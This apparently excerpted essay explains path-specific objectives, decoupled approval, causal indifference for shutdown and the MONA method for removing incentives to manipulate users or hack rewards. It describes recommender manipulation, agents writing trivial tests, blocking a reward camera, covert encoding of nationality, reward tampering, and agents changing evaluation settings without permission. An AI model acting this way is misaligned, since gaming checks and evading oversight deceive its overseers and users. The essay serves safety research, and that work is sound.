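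Whichever they use, the forecast must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the control incentive returns. The usual proofs that learning converges also require that the forecast not depend on the policy being trained. If the forecast follows the environment's actual dynamics under the agent's own behaviour, the result is the ordinary objective, which includes the control incentive.

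A bad default can undo much of the benefit. The remedy in the click example effectively used a fixed state as its baseline, which led the system to choose cats. If the designers had instead used a policy baseline whose default policy shows pandas, the default opinions would include the enthusiasm that pandas create. Pandas would then score highest again, so the system would show them and change people's opinions even though it had no incentive to do so.

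### Why experiments usually can't measure the effect

The exact objective depends on how one and the same situation would have developed under two different actions. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when controlled experiments can supply this information. Provided that the random inputs of different variables are independent, experiments cannot identify the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if and only if there is some other variable $W$ such that

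- a path of selected edges leads from $X$ to $W$;
- a path of selected edges leads from $W$ to $Y$;
- another path from $W$ to $Y$ contains an edge that is not selected.

They call $W$ a "recanting witness", because it behaves along one path as if $X$ had its new value and along another as if $X$ had its default value. (Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of the criterion contains what appears to be a stray "no", which reverses it, but their example fits the original.)

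When the state is delicate and the objective covers more than one time step, $S_1$ is a recanting witness. The reward has to depend on the value $S_1$ takes under the new action, while $Z_2$ has to depend on the value $S_1$ would have taken under the default action. A single-step objective has no such variable, so experiments are enough to estimate it.

The counterexample that Avin and colleagues use in their proof can be turned into a story about a website. The site can greet new readers with news, which is the default, or with a quiz. In trials, two thirds of readers stay when they get news and one third when they get the quiz. Like the watering figures for the two towns, these fit two quite different populations:

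- In one, a third of readers would stay only for the quiz and the rest only for news.
- In the other, a third would stay for either, a third only for news and a third for neither.

Suppose that readers who stay become interested in the site's subject, and that the site earns 1 from each reader who both stays and is interested. With interest as the delicate state, the path-specific objective scores the quiz by the share of readers who would stay if greeted with the quiz and would have become interested if greeted with news. This share is 0 in the first population and one third in the second, though no trial can distinguish the two populations.

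Designers can get an answer by adding assumptions. If they assume that a reader's responses to the quiz and to news are independent, the share is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{9}$, which is wrong for both populations. Avin and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise in linear models. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments, developed by Raghavan and Bareinboim, that change the value one mechanism receives while others receive the original. These experiments can measure some quantities that ordinary trials can't, but they don't let one reader react to two different greetings.

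This difficulty doesn't arise in a simulation, because the designers control the random inputs. They can run the default action, record the delicate state, then run the candidate action with the same random numbers and substitute the recorded values. With real users, they have to estimate those values. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, because the model that calculates the return still has no path from the action to the delicate state. However, an inaccurate estimate may lead the agent to pursue the wrong target, as happened with the panda default.

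### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Several earlier safety proposals are path-specific objectives with different baselines. One of them, optimising the current reward function, uses a fixed-state baseline in which the delicate state is the reward function. The agent also models its later actions as based on the frozen function, so this proposal corresponds to the TI-ignoring agent.

Counterfactual reward functions use a baseline policy, which by default is the designers' safe policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors, shows that this kind of construction can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent could maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on.

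A model of a reader's preferences is another fixed state if it is trained separately and frozen before the recommender starts to learn from it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a doubt about this approach, because designers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to what they read, the clicks would differ, and so would the model and the recommender trained on it. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, which can be read as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

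Decoupled approval fits the scheme less neatly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns from a user's approval of its actions. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to the approval the agent receives. An ordinary agent would get those 10 points for pressing the button and learn to press it. If a decoupled agent presses it, the points go to the action it asked about, which was drawn independently, so on average they favour no action over another.

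In symbols, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the user's true approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected learning step is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)].$$

The term in $c$ vanishes because $c$ is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is zero. This holds only if tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, and many realistic forms of tampering don't meet that condition. In a simulated 3D world, Uesato and colleagues found that standard agents tampered, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did their task well.

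Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline whose default is a fresh sample from the agent's own policy. This default changes as the agent learns, so the usual convergence proofs don't carry over. In a version based on Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues had to correct for the agent asking about some actions more often than others, because otherwise it could still learn to tamper.

The closest precursor is Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the original idea to Chris Olah. In Taylor's example, the channel to ignore is the source code of the program that determines an AI's reward. Under her rule, a policy is optimal if no other choice would have been better with the channel fixed in the state that results from following that policy. Because that state depends on the policy, the default and the optimal policy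 have to be found together.

This can have odd results, as in one of Taylor's games, where an agent can shut down at once or make ten paperclips. Making paperclips leads people to press its shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, shutting down is worth 0 and making paperclips is worth 10; if somebody does, the values are reversed. The agent can also press the button or destroy it, but these actions are never worthwhile. An agent that always shuts down would leave the button unpressed, in which case it should have made paperclips. An agent that always makes paperclips would cause people to press the button, in which case it should have shut down. The only solution is to choose between the two at random, with equal probability. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by choosing a default that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and they extend the idea to delicate and robust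 states that affect each other over many steps.

A comment on Taylor's post describes another weakness. A coin toss decides whether somebody will press a button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 1 if it isn't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip when the coin shows that the button will be pressed and a staple otherwise, which earns 1.5 on average. Under Taylor's rule, the agent ignores the coin and assumes the button has an even chance of being pressed, so it always makes paperclips and earns 1 on average. A policy baseline can do better here because it forecasts the delicate state from the current situation, which could include the coin.

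Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call Taylor's approach "causal indifference" and apply it to shutdown. Their agent maximises its normal reward in a world where people let it continue, plus a separate shutdown reward in a world where they tell it to stop. It ignores its influence on which world comes about, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the instruction to stop. It does have a reason to stay able to shut down, and to avoid creating other agents that would carry on without it. Their guarantee that the agent will obey also depends on the assumption that an agent with no interest in the instruction will leave people alert enough to give it when they should.

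## Does removing the incentive prevent the harm?

An agent can do damage without gaining anything by it. In the click example, the corrected recommender chose cat posts because it no longer got credit for changing opinions. If cat posts made readers more hostile to each other, it would keep showing them, because its objective ignores that effect too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect their method to be safe only if the delicate state is also stable. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

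Harmless examples can't prove that a state is stable, however many there are, though a single example of harm from ordinary behaviour proves that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for the program that computes a reward, because designers can isolate it, and for political opinions, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also describe how the assumption about political opinions could fail. The posts that most interest a person, given their present views, may also radicalise them, in which case a recommender would radicalise people just by showing them what they like.

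### A simulation where tastes drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated platform that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a neural network picks articles for a sample of users and receives a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more likely to return, and users grow more interested in whatever kind of article they see. Each network learns from its results, and copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones every ten steps. By default, the system gradually encourages predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes.

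The experimenters treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because a platform may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They changed the score used to select which networks survive, calculating it from baseline tastes instead of the tastes the networks had produced. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows each user the same topic more often. The remaining drift therefore results from recommending accurately, and removing the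 control incentive can't prevent it.

An earlier remedy from Krueger and co-authors moves the networks between groups of users. It looked effective at first because it slowed the networks' learning, but it later made them more accurate, and the users' tastes drifted further.

The simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, so its results don't show how fast real tastes would drift. They also don't show that less drift is better. Farquhar and colleagues could check their agent against a corrected return in the barging example, but not here, because they didn't know how users' tastes ought to develop.

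### When another variable stands in for the protected one

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection. Suppose a program in a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent, and the game earns money from the weapons players buy afterwards. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may credit the weapon for the loss and buy one. To remove the incentive to exploit this, the designers reward the program for the purchases it predicts the player would make if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match. The match also teaches the player how to play, and the designers don't mind if that affects purchases.

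In the harmless version of the example, the choice is between a longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Losing to either one teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the ranking. Once the original ranking is restored, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

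Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is just as good as the longsword but needs different skills. A player who loses to the mace both overrates it and starts to learn how to use it. To score this match, the program has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking. Its data contain no such player, and two explanations fit the players it has seen:

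| What the player learned | Ranking | Actual purchase | Prediction if rankings drive purchases | Prediction if knowledge drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword skills | Original | Longsword | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace skills | Distorted | Mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace skills | Original | Never observed | Longsword | Mace |

If the program settles on the second explanation, it will push the mace as it did before the designers changed its objective. A larger data set might include a few players who supply the missing cases, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of every player on what the artist did.

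Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, and this still holds here. The program's model has no path from its choice of opponent through the distorted ranking to its reward, yet the program still pushes the mace. The designers could also protect the player's knowledge, but each path they close leaves the program with less basis for choosing between opponents. If they closed every path, it might as well choose at random.

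Everitt agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it. He said the concept captures an agent's instrumental goals, not its side effects, which is why he and his colleagues had renamed it "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong answered that "side effect" understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

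Everitt is right about what the definition measures, but Armstrong's answer matters more to a designer. An accidental side effect could shift players' rankings in any direction, but in the mace example, the program's search for revenue consistently shifts them in the profitable direction, as deliberate manipulation would.

### Measuring side effects

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an extended version of *Agent Incentives* that forms a chapter of Carey's thesis, adds a definition that covers side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on $W$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $W$ more than some distance $c$ from where the baseline would have left it:

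$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(W_\pi(\varepsilon), W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon))] > c.$$

Here $\delta$ is any distance measure the designers choose. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent gains by moving $W$. Carey's example is a recommender whose most persuasive videos are also the ones users already prefer to click on.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and at least one utility are both downstream of the decision. If $W$ isn't downstream, no policy can affect it. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which by definition has no impact on $W$. If both are downstream, we can build a model that copies the decision to each of them. The optimal decision is then 1, and a baseline that always chooses 0 gives $W$ a different value.

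For any agent whose decision affects its utility, this criterion rules out only the variables the agent can't affect. The corrected recommender's diagram still admits an impact incentive on opinions, because the arrow from posts to opinions remains. Designers need numbers as well as a diagram to find out whether the impact is large or harmful.

Designers could also subtract a penalty $\lambda\delta$ from the agent's utility, where $\lambda$ sets its weight. This reduces the impact, but it gives the agent a control incentive on $W$, as a reward for keeping $W$ constant would. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers are worried about manipulation and users should be free to discover new interests. A penalty is better when designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it. For example, they might want a recommender to suppress posts from people trying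 to radicalise its users.

To apply the penalty, designers must predict what each user would have thought under the baseline. Carey notes that they can avoid this by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. However, this comparison would miss a recommender that converted equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

Whether an influence counts as a goal or a side effect can also depend on how the diagram represents the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, in which a program estimates $Q(s,d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,d]$, the reward it can expect after taking action $d$ in state $s$. The diagram's utility can be either the reward $R$ or the estimate $Q(s,d)$, and the program behaves the same way in both cases. If the utility is $R$, the program has a control incentive on the state that its action leads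 to, but if the utility is $Q(s,d)$, its effect on that state is only a side effect.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied the control incentive criterion to a method for training language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. An ordinary agent chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise

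$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

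Their Theorem 3.1 states that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step but not on those of later steps, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The proof applies the path criterion. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward. Under MONA, later rewards are not utilities for the current action, so no path from the action through a later state ends at a utility. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require designers to decide which parts of the environment are delicate.

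This theorem guarantees little by itself, as the Q-learning example shows. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the overseer's forecast equals the future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If getting the most reward requires reward hacking, that policy will do it, even though the agent still has no control incentive on later states. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer not approving the steps that prepare for the hack.

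In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed. The experiment compared ordinary training, in which the program's reward also affected how the model learned to write tests, with a method that used the same rewards but prevented this effect.

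After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

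A second experiment involves reward-input tampering. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates in the first two rows below from the original experiment's published data and trained the agent in the third row.

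| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA also trained the trick out of an agent that began training by always using it, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering it. But the ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, and real designers would rarely have one. Heath replaced this approval with two learned classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. The resulting agent didn't hack, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

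Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the hacking back. In a third experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its summary alone. The data was invented so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, while cash flow predicted that decision only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, but MONA training did not. Farquhar and colleagues then let a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval. The model learned to hack again by writing summaries that steered the frozen copy.

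MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. And it may perform worse, because it learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to top players but won the game for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

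### Do trained models pursue their reward?

All these incentive definitions describe optimal policies, but a trained model may have learned a different one. The loan experiment provided an accidental example. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the model would have received more reward for stating it openly. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began, and so rarely tried the option with the higher reward.

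*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) gave an early sign that language models might tamper with rewards. Carson Denison and co-authors trained models on tasks with easy loopholes, such as flattering the user, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward. This showed that exploiting loopholes could spread from one kind of task to another, but not that the models were pursuing reward in general.

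A more direct test would reward the model for acting against users' wishes and make sure it knew about the conflict. If the model chose the reward over users' wishes more often as training went on, training would be making it more like the reward-seeking agent assumed in the diagrams. But this would not show that the model would tamper with the grader, only that it does what the grader rewards.

According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings without permission in July 2026. The incident doesn't show that the agents were pursuing a training reward, because an evaluation is not a training reward.
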